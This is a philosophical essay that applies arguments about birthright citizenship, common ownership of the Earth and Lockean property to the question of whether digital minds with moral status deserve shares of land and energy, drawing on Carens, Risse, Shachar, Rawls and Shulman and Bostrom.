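
The difference is real, but it does not help defenders of birthright citizenship. A lord with an entailed estate could say that he had no power to share it, but the citizens of a democracy can change their rules, so they are more responsible than he was for the exclusions they keep. Someone in Chad may be free to leave, but she has no vote on who may become a Swedish citizen.

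Moltchanova also argues that citizenship creates the group that governs itself, while property is a relation among people who already belong to such a group. This makes citizenship harder to redistribute than land, since handing out memberships changes who makes the political community's decisions. The argument does not show that the community should keep all the wealth that comes with membership.

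Muñiz-Fraticelli's most interesting objection is that citizenship is often less scarce than land. Land is rivalrous, meaning one person's use leaves less for others. Citizenship is often more like membership of a club with plenty of room, because a new citizen takes little from the existing ones and may make them richer by working. He makes an exception for the poorest citizens of rich countries, who might face more competition for jobs and welfare. *The Citizenship Shibboleth*, a critical notice of the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, likewise argues that Shachar treats birthright citizenship as a zero-sum game, in which the winners live well at the losers' expense, and that her indictment is unconvincing.

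If the objection is right, citizenship is less like an entailed estate, but it is also harder to see why rich countries should be so reluctant to share it. A country that admits a nurse may lose nothing, whereas a landowner who gives away half his fields has half as much land. The resources in dispute with digital minds are much more like land, because a kilowatt-hour that runs a data centre cannot also heat a house, and a field under solar panels may grow no wheat. The comparison with entailed estates may therefore fit these resources better than it fits citizenship, but humans would also have more to lose by sharing them.

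### How much citizenship is worth

Spiro (2012), in *Citizenship as Property, Not So Valuable*, questions whether the inheritance is worth much. He thinks Shachar confuses citizenship with legal residence. A foreigner with permanent residence can enter the country, work there and use nearly all of citizens' rights, sometimes including a vote in local elections. Spiro imagines an auction in which permits to live in the United States would fetch a high price, while citizenship without the right of residence would sell for very little. Some investors were already committing a million dollars to get a residence permit. He also cites anecdotal evidence that higher fees had deterred some eligible immigrants from becoming American citizens, which suggests that they did not think citizenship was worth even a thousand dollars.

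Shachar replied that Spiro's view fits a small elite who already hold the citizenship of a rich country. She pointed to investors willing to pay for entry to the United States, Germany or Britain, and to the ten million or more people who applied each year for fewer than 50,000 American diversity visas. She also noted that immigrants to Canada and the United States from poorer and less democratic countries naturalise sooner, and in larger proportions, than those from other rich countries.

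The first two pieces of evidence do not really answer Spiro, because investor programmes and diversity visas offer residence, which he agrees is valuable. Shachar admits that it is hard to tell whether people want residence or citizenship. The naturalisation rates are better evidence, because the immigrants who naturalised already had residence and still wanted something more.

They may want the security of citizenship, which living in a country does not provide by itself. Shachar describes Sandra McIntyre, who lived in Canada for more than fifty years, raised her children there and voted in every election. In her late fifties she applied for a passport and learned that she was not a citizen. Her mother had given birth just across the American border, and her parents, lawful immigrants to Canada, had driven her home a few hours later. Shachar also mentions the hundreds of thousands of people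 who came to the United States as small children without legal status, grew up there and could face deportation to countries they barely knew.

Spiro's point mostly concerns what to call the inheritance. A citizen by birth gets a permanent right to live in her country without applying for it, and bidders at Spiro's auction would be paying for this right. If residence is the valuable part, most people still inherit it.

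### A lottery without players

The word "lottery" in Shachar's title suggests that birth distributes citizenship by luck. Rawls used the same metaphor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck*, he described a person's starting point in life as the outcome of a social lottery, which gives her a family and a class, and a natural lottery, which gives her biological potentials. Nobody deserves to win a lottery, so he thought nobody could justify a better starting point by claiming to deserve it.

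In an ordinary lottery, though, someone buys a ticket and then wins or loses. We call the winner lucky because the same person would have been worse off if another number had come up. Nobody enters a lottery before being born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutive Luck* describes the worry that talk of a lottery for a person's most basic features assumes "bare selves", which exist before they have any features.

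The philosopher Susan Hurley raised this worry in *Justice, Luck, and Knowledge* (2003). In her view, it may have been lucky for the rest of us that a certain sperm met a certain egg and Mozart was born. But it was not lucky for Mozart in the sense that he might have been somebody else, because he would not have existed if they had not met.

This rests on Saul Kripke's thesis, defended in his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, that a thing's origin is essential to it. A wooden table could have been painted a different colour, but a table made from a different block of wood would have been a different table, however similar it looked. Likewise, Queen Elizabeth II could have led a different life, but a child from a different sperm and egg would not have been her. The thesis is disputed, though many philosophers find it plausible.

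Even if Kripke is right, the claim that citizenship is a lottery mostly holds. If McIntyre's mother had given birth a few miles away in Ontario, McIntyre would have been the same person, but Canadian. A Nigerian child's parents could have moved to Norway before she was born. Luck in this sense requires only that the same person could have had a better or worse outcome, not that she existed before the outcome was settled.

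The thesis makes the idea of a birth lottery harder to apply to digital minds than to humans. If an AI system originated in a particular training run, rather than from a sperm and an egg, and its origin is essential to it, then it could never have been a human. It therefore seems odd to call it unlucky not to have been born one. An emulation of a particular person's brain is a less clear case. On some views of personal identity, it might be that person continuing in another form, and so would already have had a human birth. On other views, it would be a new being whose origin was the scan.

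But a digital mind can complain that it has less than humans have, rather than that it isn't human. Its share could have been different even if its origin could not. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes this point about people. Even if a person's origin is fixed, her genes and surroundings could have differed, so it is doubtful that any level of benefits was impossible for her. The same seems true of a digital mind, which might have been rich if the law had allowed it to own land. Missing out on that wealth is bad luck in the ordinary sense, provided the same mind would still have existed under the different law.

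### Arbitrariness without luck

Another reply does not depend on luck. If Kripke is right, a medieval nobleman could not have been born to peasants, because their child would have come from a different sperm and egg. This would have been a poor defence of his privileges, because descent from a nobleman was no good reason for having them, whether or not he could have had other parents. Similarly, a digital mind can argue that being digital is no good reason for it to go without land or energy, whether or not it could have been human.

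This uses "arbitrary" to mean morally irrelevant. Philosophers also have a weaker notion of luck that doesn't require anyone to exist before the draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls it "thin" luck, and one form of it covers whatever a person is not morally responsible for. By that standard everyone's origin is a matter of luck, including a digital mind's. Diabetes is also a matter of luck in this sense without being an injustice, so thin luck alone does not show that a human's position is unjust.

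Hurley similarly argued, in a published exchange with Arneson, that the aim of neutralising luck can neither specify an equal distribution nor justify one. We might use this aim to decide which advantages are open to redistribution, but not how to share them out. If a human and a digital mind have done nothing to earn a supply of electricity, each would be equally lucky to receive half of it, so we need some further principle to explain why half is the right amount.

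Rawls's veil of ignorance can help to find that principle without a lottery, because the veil only has to hide information. We don't need to picture the people behind it as souls waiting to be born, which would bring back the bare selves. An examiner who marks scripts without names can't favour her nephew, because she doesn't know whose work she is reading. She doesn't have to think that one student could have been another. Similarly, Rawls hid race and sex from the people behind the veil without needing to claim that anyone could have belonged to a different race.

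Rawls did not apply the veil to digital minds, but it could also hide whether someone is biological or digital. The people choosing would know that both kinds of mind exist, that some digital minds have the same moral status as humans, and what each kind needs to live well. They would have to choose rules for land and energy that they could still accept after learning which kind they were. A rule that gave everything to humans because they were human would be hard to accept, but they might easily accept one that reserved enough farmland to feed humans, who need food to survive when digital minds do not.

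So the charge of arbitrariness does not depend on the claim that a digital mind could have been human. But without that claim, it loses some of the lottery's appeal to the imagination. A Swede can think that she might have been born in Chad if her parents had lived there, and the thought may make her more willing to share. A human probably can't think, in the same way, that she might have been an AI system. The lottery also seemed to offer a short proof that nobody's advantages from birth are fair, because nobody chose their birth. Without that proof, we have to examine each advantage separately, and some human advantages, like the farmland, may turn out to be justified by good reasons.

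## What gives humans a claim to the Earth's resources

A human baby born in 2060 would inherit natural resources that nobody made, such as sunlight, land, water and minerals, along with things people made, such as chips, power stations, laws and hospitals. The makers may have a kind of claim to what they made that nobody has to sunlight. Many useful things combine the two, such as a solar farm, which uses land and sunlight as well as panels that people designed and built. Digital minds might therefore have a claim to a share of the sunlight but not of the panels.

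The philosopher Mathias Risse relies on this distinction in arguing that humanity owns the Earth in common. In *On the Morality of Immigration* (2008), he admits that the line has blurred, since people have reclaimed land from the sea and extracted gas from rubbish dumps, but he thinks we understand it well enough. *Humanity's Collective Ownership of the Earth and Immigration* gives three differences. Produced resources are somebody's accomplishment. They also depend on knowledge and skills built up by a society in which only some people took part. Finally, humans need natural resources in a way they don't need produced ones, because human life depends on the whole Earth system, including its climate and atmosphere, but not on the whole of human culture. Risse thinks that for much of history, most communities could have survived the disappearance of 97% of humanity.

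One objection is that a new generation made neither kind of resource. Risse imagines two boys born on the same day, Nazaire in Haiti and Nicholas in the United States. Neither has built anything. Why should Nicholas grow up with a claim to American wealth and Nazaire only with a claim to Haitian wealth? Risse replies that each boy has claims against the people who caused him to exist. They owe him an upbringing that will let him get on in the society where he will probably live, so Risse argues that we should treat the boys as growing members of different communities.

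This reply does little to justify humans keeping produced wealth from digital minds. A company that switches on a digital mind causes it to exist, just as parents cause a child to exist. If the company intends the mind to work in a Swedish hospital, Risse's reasoning suggests that the company owes it whatever it needs to manage there. Humans also won't always be able to say that they alone made the wealth. Digital minds that design chips and run power stations will have contributed to it, unlike Nicholas at birth.

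Data may be a harder case. In *Political Theory of the Digital Age*, Risse argues that control over the patterns companies find in data about people's behaviour should be collective, because so many people's actions produce these patterns that nobody can say who contributed what. He adds that the companies that collect the data should be paid fairly. The writing that developers use to train AI systems seems similar. If it belongs to humans collectively, they may have a claim on the profits of the companies that use it. Their claim on what a digital mind later earns is less clear, since a teacher has no claim on her former pupils' wages.

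### First occupancy

Humans might say they were here first. On this view, whoever first occupies unowned land may keep it, and latecomers have to accept what is left.

But other animals were here before humans. Nautilus' *Should Marine Species Own the High Seas* proposes that every whale, sea turtle and anemone has a right to own its part of the ocean. Most people would probably reject this, perhaps because an anemone can't understand ownership. That may be a good reason, but it has nothing to do with who came first, and it would not exclude a digital mind that understood ownership.

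The principle also favours whoever came earlier, human or not. A digital mind that had been running since 2040 would have priority over a baby born in 2060. To give the baby priority, we would have to treat humanity as a single occupant whose claim passes to every new human, and being first does not justify that rule of inheritance.

First occupancy also doesn't show how much the occupants may keep. Risse imagines that the population of the United States shrinks to two people, who use electronic surveillance to keep everyone else out. He thinks they should let others in because they are using so little of the land. This seems right, since living in a house in Ohio doesn't make someone an occupant of Nevada. By the same reasoning, humans who have never used the sunlight falling on a remote desert can hardly claim it by first occupancy.

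Humans have also held the Earth for a long time without any digital mind objecting. Under the legal doctrine of adverse possession, a person who openly occupies someone else's property for long enough can become its owner if the original owner knows and does nothing. Risse uses a moral version of this doctrine to defend illegal immigrants in the United States, who live and work there with the country's knowledge. It gives little support to humans' claim to the Earth, because digital minds could not have objected before they existed. Digital minds might eventually use the doctrine if people let them run openly for years on hardware that belonged to someone else.

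### Labour and Locke's condition

John Locke thought that a person could come to own unowned land by working on it. If she clears a field and plants it, she has mixed her labour with it, and others may not take it from her. He added a condition, now often called the Lockean proviso, that she must leave enough, and as good, for others.

Labour gives a reason to exclude people who have not worked. This reason is stronger for produced resources than for natural ones, since the builder of a solar farm made the farm but not the Sun. It excludes idle humans as well as idle digital minds, and it supports the claims of digital minds that work. Humans who inherit land can say that their ancestors worked it and were entitled to pass it on. But if owners may give their property to whomever they like, some may give it to digital minds.

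If some digital minds have the same moral status as humans, it is hard to see why they should not count among the "others" in Locke's condition. A defender of present holdings might reply that the condition applied only when someone first took the land, before digital minds existed. But that would also exclude every human born since. If the condition instead continues to apply as new people are born, it should also apply as new digital minds are created. Either way, it gives no reason to treat a human newborn better than a digital mind of the same age.

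Minds that can be copied are a problem for a continuing condition. A farmer who left enough for everyone last year could be in breach this year because a company has made a million copies of a digital mind. It seems more reasonable to hold the company responsible for the copies than to blame the farmer.

It is also unclear how much must be left for others. Abizadeh (2013), in *A Critique of the “Common Ownership of the Earth” Thesis*, explains that Risse rejects unrestricted appropriation because it could leave some people unable to meet their basic needs. Risse would accept conditional appropriation only if the condition were exactly that everyone can meet those needs. If we extend this to digital minds, humans would have to leave them enough electricity to keep running, but not necessarily half the land.

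### "It's our country" and "it's our planet"

People often defend border controls by saying, "It's our country. We can let in or keep out whomever we want." Carens interprets this as a claim about property and argues that it fails whether the property is individual or collective.

For individual property, Carens uses Nozick's theory, which follows Locke. It holds that everyone has the same natural rights, including the right to acquire and exchange property, and that the state exists only to protect these rights. The state must protect foreigners' rights as well as citizens', because it has a near-monopoly on enforcing rights in its territory. If an American farmer wanted to hire workers from Mexico and the government stopped them from coming, it would violate the farmer's rights as well as the workers'. American workers might lose by the competition, but Nozick denies that anyone has a right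 to protection from competition. Mexicans without job offers could come too, as long as they didn't steal, trespass or otherwise violate anyone's rights. An American who disliked foreigners could keep them off her own land and refuse to sell them food, just as she could with other Americans, but she could not stop her neighbour from dealing with foreigners.

Nozick does allow people to form small communities that pool their property, make decisions by majority vote and choose their members, provided that anyone is free to leave. If the citizens of the United States owned its land collectively, the majority could keep foreigners out, but it could also divide up a rich citizen's estate. People who believe in strong individual property rights want to prevent such redistribution, and Nozick explicitly denies that a nation's land is the collective property of its citizens. But a theory of individual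 property gives the state no right to exclude foreigners.

Carens does not apply this argument to digital minds, but someone who says "it's our planet" seems to face the same choice between individual and collective ownership. If individuals own the Earth's resources, a landowner may refuse to sell electricity to a digital mind, but her neighbour may sell it, and humanity has no right to forbid the sale. If humanity owns the Earth collectively, a Texan rancher who invokes that ownership against digital minds must accept that humanity might give half his ranch to people in Chad. Humanity also differs from Nozick's small communities, because nobody is free to leave the Earth.

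The argument about individual property applies only partly to digital minds. Carens can assume that Mexican workers have the same natural rights as Americans, but someone would have to show that digital minds have them too. A mind that hasn't been created can't take part in an exchange, so a ban on creating it could violate only the rights of the humans who wanted to create it.

The argument about collective property is weaker when applied to the planet than to countries. It exposes an inconsistency in people who want to exclude outsiders but oppose redistribution. Someone who would gladly share the ranch with people in Chad can consistently say "it's our planet", because owners can redistribute among themselves without including anyone else. To answer her, we have to ask why only humans should be owners.

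Her position still has a problem that the national version lacks. A foreigner whom Sweden turns away has another country to live in, however poor. A digital mind that humans shut out of the Earth's energy might be unable to run anywhere else, so a right to exclude it would need a much stronger justification.

### Common ownership of the Earth

The idea that humanity owns the Earth in common was central to seventeenth-century political philosophy. Hugo Grotius, Locke and others took it from the Book of Genesis, in which God gives the Earth to humankind, and used it to judge the claims of the new colonial powers. Risse wants a version that does not depend on religion.

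According to Abizadeh, Risse argues from three premises. Humans need the Earth's original resources to live or do anything at all. Satisfying basic human needs matters morally, and more than any environmental value. Nobody made these resources, so nobody can claim them as an accomplishment. Risse concludes that each human has a right to use them to meet her basic needs. He compares the Earth to an old village common, which every villager could use and none could close to the others.

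Common ownership in this sense also limits border controls. Risse would divide the value of the resources in a country by its population. If the result is above the average for all countries, the country is underusing its share and should admit more immigrants. The value would depend on soil, climate, minerals and technology, and nobody has a good way to measure it yet. As a very rough guide, Risse uses population density, which in 2008 was about 80 people per square mile in the United States, 600 in Germany and 2,600 in Bangladesh. He thinks an underusing country that refuses immigrants acts unreasonably, but acts unjustly only if the refusal prevents people from meeting their basic needs. *On Collective Ownership of the Earth* (2014) points out that a state that claims territory is claiming control of scarce goods, so the claim has to satisfy a principle that could be justified to all humans.

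The argument refers to humans, but little in it applies only to them. Digital minds would also need energy and materials to exist, and if they had moral status, their needs would matter morally. Because nobody made the Sun, a Swede cannot claim more sunlight than someone in Chad, and for the same reason a human cannot claim more than a digital mind.

Risse says that common ownership holds only among humans. It covers how they divide whatever they are entitled to after we have accounted for animals and the environment, and he denies that this is human chauvinism. The restriction makes his view easier to accept, but it also means that the view can't justify keeping resources from digital minds, because it doesn't determine how large the human share should be.

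Abizadeh argues that ownership normally includes a right to exclude someone. Common owners can't exclude one another, so any such right must be against non-humans. Risse would then have to show that human needs come first, but Abizadeh complains that Risse merely calls deep ecology, which values nature for its own sake, "rather extreme". Abizadeh adds that a right against non-humans seems to imply that they have a duty to respect it, and it would be strange to give them duties while denying that they could have any claim to the resources.

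Giving duties to a jellyfish sounds strange, but a digital mind might be able to understand and obey a rule of property, so it could have a duty to respect the human share. Humans would then be asking it to accept a division of the Earth, and it could reasonably ask what that division left for it.

Humans might also appeal to partiality. Shulman and Bostrom mention the view that a species may favour its own members over equally deserving outsiders, as states favour their own citizens. They warn that people have used similar views to justify oppressing other humans, and ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy. Partiality has nothing to do with who made the Earth. It would also justify digital minds in favouring one another, which might be bad for humans if the digital minds became more powerful.

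Even if digital minds deserve a share, it would be a mistake for Risse's formula to count each of them as one person. Suppose Canada is underusing its territory and ought to admit immigrants. If digital minds counted toward its population, Canada could switch on several hundred million of them, and the value of its resources per head would fall sharply. It could then turn away human immigrants, although nobody had less land than before. The average for all countries would also fall a little, which could put other countries under more pressure to admit people. A workable formula would have to account for how much each mind needs.

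### Equal shares

Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne are proponents of left-libertarianism, which combines strong rights over oneself with an egalitarian view of natural resources. Steiner defends a principle that *Immigration and Equal Ownership of the Earth* calls Equal Division, under which each person has a claim to an equal share of the value of the Earth's natural resources. A person who holds land worth more than their share could pay others for the excess, so we wouldn't need to cut the planet into billions of plots.

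Equal Division, like common ownership, is plausible because nobody made the resources. If one person had made all the oil, it would be odd to start by giving everybody an equal share of it. But digital minds can also appeal to the fact that nobody made the resources. A defender of Equal Division could reply that only persons get shares. This would exclude digital minds only if none of them were persons, which is a claim about their moral status rather than about the resources.

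Risse objects that we can't divide the Earth's resources equally because we have no way to measure the value of them all. Abizadeh replies that we can often tell which of two divisions is more equal without measuring either exactly. That seems right, but digital minds would make the measuring harder. A fertile valley is worth a great deal to humans because they need food, while a digital mind might value it only as a site for solar panels.

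The choice between common ownership and equal shares would matter far more with digital minds than it does among humans, whose needs are fairly similar. In Shulman and Bostrom's energy example, a human needs 120 times as much energy as a digital mind. If there are equal numbers of each, dividing the energy in proportion to need gives humans about 99% of it, and dividing it into equal shares gives them half. If there are 120 digital minds for every human, humans get half when energy is divided by need and less than 1% when it is divided equally. Equal shares might then leave humans without enough to live on while digital minds had energy to spare.

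Abizadeh also discusses joint ownership, under which all the owners decide together how to use the Earth. Requiring everyone's consent would be absurd, since a person could starve waiting for it. He suggests that the owners might instead use some form of majority rule. Among humans and digital minds, majority rule could give control of the Earth to whichever group multiplied faster, unless the rules protected each individual's right to meet her needs.

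### Risse on artificial minds

In *Moral Status and Political Membership* (2023), a chapter of the same book, Risse argues that we should not deny a conscious machine moral status just because it isn't made of organic matter. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson once wrote that robots should be slaves. Risse replies that creating something does not always give people the right to own it, since parents may not own their children, although Roman law gave fathers something like that right. He thinks at some point a robot would be conscious enough that it should not be property.

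Risse finds it harder to say whether such machines should be members of a political community. He begins with Hannah Arendt's view of politics, in which people settle matters by persuasion and jointly maintain a world that earlier people's actions created. An intelligent and self-conscious machine might lack the rationality that this requires. Risse takes the distinction between intelligence and rationality from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. An intelligent being can work out how things in the world are connected, and a rational being can also examine its own motives and ask whether they are good reasons for acting. A machine might know all of recorded history and play Go better than any human without being able to examine its motives in this way.

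If machines turn out to be rational in Korsgaard's sense, and nothing else sets humans apart, Risse thinks they should be full members. If they aren't rational, they might still be citizens of some kind. He cites Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, who propose treating animals that live among us as fellow citizens, with humans speaking for them when necessary.

Risse also considers a faster scenario, in which superintelligent machines appear suddenly and humans have to hope that the machines will recognise humans' moral status. He suggests that humans and machines might both accept public reason, Rawls's idea that people with conflicting views of the world can conduct politics on terms they all find reasonable. He calls this speculative. In *Brave New World*, a blog post about the book, Risse (2023) says it might take decades or centuries before we have to accept that AI is conscious, and it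 might never happen, but philosophers should start thinking about it now.

The chapter is about moral status and membership, not who owns the Earth, but it has an odd result when combined with Risse's work on immigration. He ties claims to produced wealth to membership of a community, and he would allow rational machines to be members. However, he restricts common ownership of natural resources to humans. A digital citizen of Sweden might therefore have a claim to a share in the electricity grid, which Swedes built, without co-owning the sunlight, which nobody made. If anything, we should expect its claim to the sunlight to be stronger.

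### How much humans could keep

Humans have a more convincing case for claiming some of the Earth's resources than for claiming all of them. They could appeal to their dependence on the planet, to needs that digital minds may not share, and to the plans they have already made. Each of these reasons supports a claim to a different amount of resources.

The most far-reaching reason is that humans can't live without the Earth. Risse calls it humanity's natural habitat, because humans need its climate, atmosphere and living things to survive. Shulman and Bostrom note that digital minds need not suffer from bad weather, pollution or disease. Digital minds could perhaps also run in a desert or in orbit. Humans could therefore refuse any use of the planet that would make the air unbreathable or the climate intolerable, even if it would power a great many digital minds. They could also keep enough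 fresh water and farmland for everyone to live decently. This claim would last as long as there were humans, but it does not extend to desert sunlight that no human or ecosystem needs. Other animals also depend on the Earth, so humans couldn't make the claim for themselves alone.

Humans and digital minds have different needs, which supports giving some resources entirely to humans, such as drinking water and the farmland that people behind the veil of ignorance might reserve for them. Shulman and Bostrom think that treating very different minds differently need not be discriminatory, though they make an exception for minds very similar to ours, such as brain emulations. The difference in needs supports the human claim less when both need the same resource, such as energy, which could support far more digital life than human life. Humans then have a secure claim only if each individual's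 survival matters more than the total amount of life.

People's plans can justify only a limited and temporary claim to resources. People take out mortgages, plant orchards and save for retirement because they expect to keep what they own, and a sudden loss could ruin lives they have spent decades building. But feudal lords also made plans that relied on their serfs' labour. This might have justified giving the lords time to adjust, but it did not justify letting their descendants keep the serfs. Similarly, people's plans could justify letting them keep their homes and ordinary savings for life, or compensating them for a loss. They could not justify a permanent human claim to unmined minerals, or give a claim to a baby born in 2060, who would have made no plans.

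Expressing any of these claims as a percentage may be misleading. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans with giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They think the second policy might be at least 90% as good from an ordinary human perspective, because digital minds could make the world astronomically richer. In that case, 0.01% might be far more than humans have today. But 0.01% of the farmland now in use would feed only a tiny fraction of humanity. A claim based on need is a claim to a certain amount of food, clean air and energy, whatever fraction of the total that is.

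## Digital minds that already exist

Suppose that in 2045 a digital mind has spent five years scheduling operations at a hospital in Stockholm. It has the same moral status as its human colleagues, but it owns nothing, and the company that owns its hardware is allowed to switch it off. It asks why a baby born in the hospital that morning has a claim to Sweden's land and energy while a digital mind has none.

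This mind already exists, so its complaint doesn't raise the puzzles about minds that nobody ever creates. We can ask whether the baby's advantage has the three features that make citizenship resemble feudal rank: people inherit it, it greatly affects their lives, and the law stops others from acquiring it.

### The three feudal features

The baby inherits her advantage. She is human because her parents are, and the law lets humans inherit land. The hospital mind's position also comes from its origin. If the company copies it, the copy will also be digital and own nothing, much as a peasant's children were peasants.

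The comparison to inherited status applies less well to emulations. Suppose a surgeon has her brain scanned, and the emulation remembers her childhood and training. If the emulation is still the surgeon, it had a human's rights until the scan, so its complaint is more like that of a nobleman who lost his title than that of a peasant born without one.

The second feature, the effect on a life, is very strong for energy and hardware. A digital mind stops without electricity, while someone born in a poor country usually has some food, a home and relatives. Shulman and Bostrom think competition could push digital minds' wages down to the bare cost of running them. Owners might erase older minds to make room for more productive ones. Many mature digital minds could then be likely to die young despite being able to live for a very long time, which might give them an especially strong claim to resources.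 But the effect is weak for much of what humans inherit, since a digital mind may live well in a virtual house and would hardly be affected by losing a wheat field.

The third feature applies more strongly to digital minds than to migrants. A Nigerian who gets permission to live in Sweden can eventually apply for citizenship, and a few peasants became nobles, but a digital mind can't become human by moving to another country. A defender of the human advantage might reply that this limit comes from nature, but the hospital mind is asking to own things rather than to become human, and the law decides who may do that.

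The law already lets some non-humans own things. Many countries treat corporations as legal persons, which can hold property and sue. New Zealand has recognised rivers as legal persons, and India has recognised certain gods. The historian Yuval Noah Harari discussed these examples in a speech at Davos in January 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He said that humans make the decisions for all of them, whereas AI systems will soon be able to run a bank account or a company themselves. He asked the leaders in his audience whether their countries would recognise "AI immigrants" as legal persons.

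Harari compared AIs to immigrants who would take jobs, transform local cultures and probably be loyal to a company or government abroad. He also said that AIs have no body or mind, and that there is no evidence that they can feel anything. His comparison is about what immigration does to the country that receives it, while Carens's comparison of citizenship to feudal privilege is about the person whom the country keeps out. If Harari is right that AIs have no minds, a country that refuses to recognise them is not keeping anyone out.

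*Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood*, a post in the newsletter Future of Citizenship, reports that Harari proposed the ban in a separate interview at Davos, and that some US states have already moved to deny AI legal personhood. The post argues, as Harari does, that legal personhood is a poor fit for AI, because it lets a group of humans share risk and an AI system is not a group of humans. The president of a condominium board, for example, can order a new staircase without risking her own savings.

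This is a good reason not to treat AI systems as a kind of company. But a digital mind with moral status would have a different reason to want legal personhood, namely to protect its own interests. Under a ban with no exception for such minds, none could ever gain that status, and the hospital mind could work for a century and still have no right to own the computer it runs on.

### Serfs and foreigners

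The feudal comparison fits migrants least well on the question of work, because a rich state may want nothing from the foreigner it turns away, whereas the hospital relies on its digital mind every day.

Ball-Blakely's three conditions for domination, which he applied to workers in poor countries, fit the hospital mind better than they fit most migrants. The company has far more power than the mind does. The mind can't leave unless someone else with suitable hardware agrees to run it. And if the law treats it as property, nothing prevents the company from altering it or switching it off. Wellman replies that citizens of rich states have too little to do with distant foreigners to oppress them, but the company can't use that defense because it runs the mind.

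A digital mind may be worse off than a serf in one respect, because its owner's self-interest would do much less to protect it. A lord who starved his serfs lost his harvest, and new serfs took years to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom note that the owner of a digital mind could delete it and immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition.

A digital mind that ran on its own solar-powered satellite, did no work for humans and asked for some land would be in a different position, more like that of the foreigner at the border. The company might also say that the hospital mind enjoys its work and doesn't want to leave. Whether this answers the complaint depends partly on whether the company designed the mind to feel that way, which is an issue for the rules people set before creating a mind.

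### Who counts as an equal

The peasant's complaint is that the law ranks her below her moral equals, so it matters which digital minds are humans' moral equals. Philosophers who discuss AI have mostly looked to sentience, usually understood as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) proposes a different test, taken from Rawls's *Political Liberalism*. Rawls counts someone as a full and equal member of society if she has two moral powers. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which lets her understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, a view of what is worth pursuing in life.

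Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so a machine that felt nothing could in principle be a person. Philosophers show no sign of agreeing about whether computers can be sentient, and Rawls wanted political principles that people could accept without settling such disputes. Sentience may not secure much protection, either. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar remark that nobody really doubts that pigs are sentient, yet this does little to help pigs. They think an AI system with both powers would deserve more than protection from suffering, as a human does.

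They don't believe any present AI system has the two powers, and they expect developers would have to build them in deliberately. A person exercises these powers over a whole life, so a copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes might be sentient without being a person. The hospital mind, which has worked for five years, is a better candidate for personhood.

The test would change who can make the peasant's complaint. An unfeeling machine with both of Rawls's moral powers would be an equal member of society in his sense, while a digital mind that could suffer but not reason about justice would not, though it would still have a claim to protection. Many people will think this counts against the test, because it is hard to see what an unfeeling machine loses when it is switched off. Perhaps it loses the projects it was pursuing, but it is unclear how bad that is for a being that feels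 nothing.

Human babies raise another difficulty, since they don't yet have a sense of justice. If the baby in Stockholm counts as an equal because she will develop one, a digital mind partway through its training might count for the same reason. If she counts because she is human, then the two powers don't make her an equal, and we still have to explain why being human matters.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see four possible responses to artificial persons. We could add sentience to Rawls's test, abandon the test, give artificial persons exactly the same rights as humans, or accept them as persons and rethink what different kinds of persons owe one another. They tentatively prefer the last option. Artificial persons would differ from humans in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to go on existing, and why they would cooperate with others, so identical treatment would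 be hard to justify.

This seems sensible, but a defender of rank could use the same reasoning as an excuse. A lord might have agreed that peasants were persons but said they were a different kind, with simpler needs. We need some way to tell real differences from excuses.

### Differences that matter

Shulman and Bostrom offer two principles from an earlier paper by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The principle of substrate non-discrimination is that two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of. The principle of ontogeny non-discrimination is the same, except that the two beings differ only in how they came into existence.

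These principles rule out the crudest arguments for ranking humans above digital minds. If the surgeon's emulation functions as her brain does and has the same experiences, it has the same moral status as she does, even though it runs on silicon and was created from a scan. But the principles don't determine who gets what. The surgeon and her emulation may be equals, but both remember buying the same flat, and their equality doesn't settle which of them owns it.

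The principles also apply directly only to very similar minds, and most digital minds may be nothing like a human. Shulman and Bostrom expect some to differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. The hospital mind wasn't copied from a brain, so the principles suggest only that silicon and an industrial origin don't lower its status by themselves. Its other differences from humans might matter, and we have to consider them separately.

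Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing a proposed rule for digital minds by asking whether we would accept it for non-digital beings in similar circumstances. In their example, if humans could make exact copies of themselves, the side that could afford the most copies might win every election. People would probably change the constitution, perhaps by making anyone who created a copy share her voting power with it. If that rule would be fair to humans who could copy themselves, it is also fair to digital minds with the same ability.

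A rule that digital minds may own nothing does badly on this test. Nobody would accept it for humans who could copy themselves, because being able to make copies is no reason to stop someone from buying what she needs to stay alive. A rule that gave farmland to humans does better, since we would accept a similar rule among humans if only some of them needed to eat.

Differences from humans can also favour digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom say that differences that make a digital mind's needs weightier than a human's do not justify treating it worse. They also say that we should not treat digital minds with animal-like capacities as we now treat animals, because much of that treatment is, in their view, horrific abuse.

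### One human month of energy

The most important difference may be how much energy each kind of mind needs. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, supporting one human for a month takes as much energy as running ten digital minds for a year, so a power station that could support 1,000 humans could support 120,000 digital minds.

If the aim is to produce as much well-being as possible, the digital minds should get the energy whenever a month of digital life is worth more than 1/120 of a month of human life. Even strong doubt about their moral status may not change this. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that the digital minds have any well-being, but that if they do, their lives are as good as ours. The expected value of running them is then 1.2 human months (120 × 0.01), which is still more than the one month of human life the same energy would support.

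The number could also be larger. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds might run thousands of times faster than human brains, and that the time a mind experiences is the right measure of what it gains from a longer life. If the ten minds ran 1,000 times as fast on the same energy, the ratio would be 120,000 to one. But faster minds need more hardware. At low speeds, doubling a mind's speed would nearly double its cost, so speed alone would do little to change the ratio.

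Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that simple utilitarianism would require humans to give everything to super-beneficiaries and to die out once humans were no longer useful, but they note that this conflicts with many moral theories. Most people already reject similar reasoning about humans. A patient on a ventilator uses more electricity than a healthy person, but that doesn't justify unplugging him to heat several flats.

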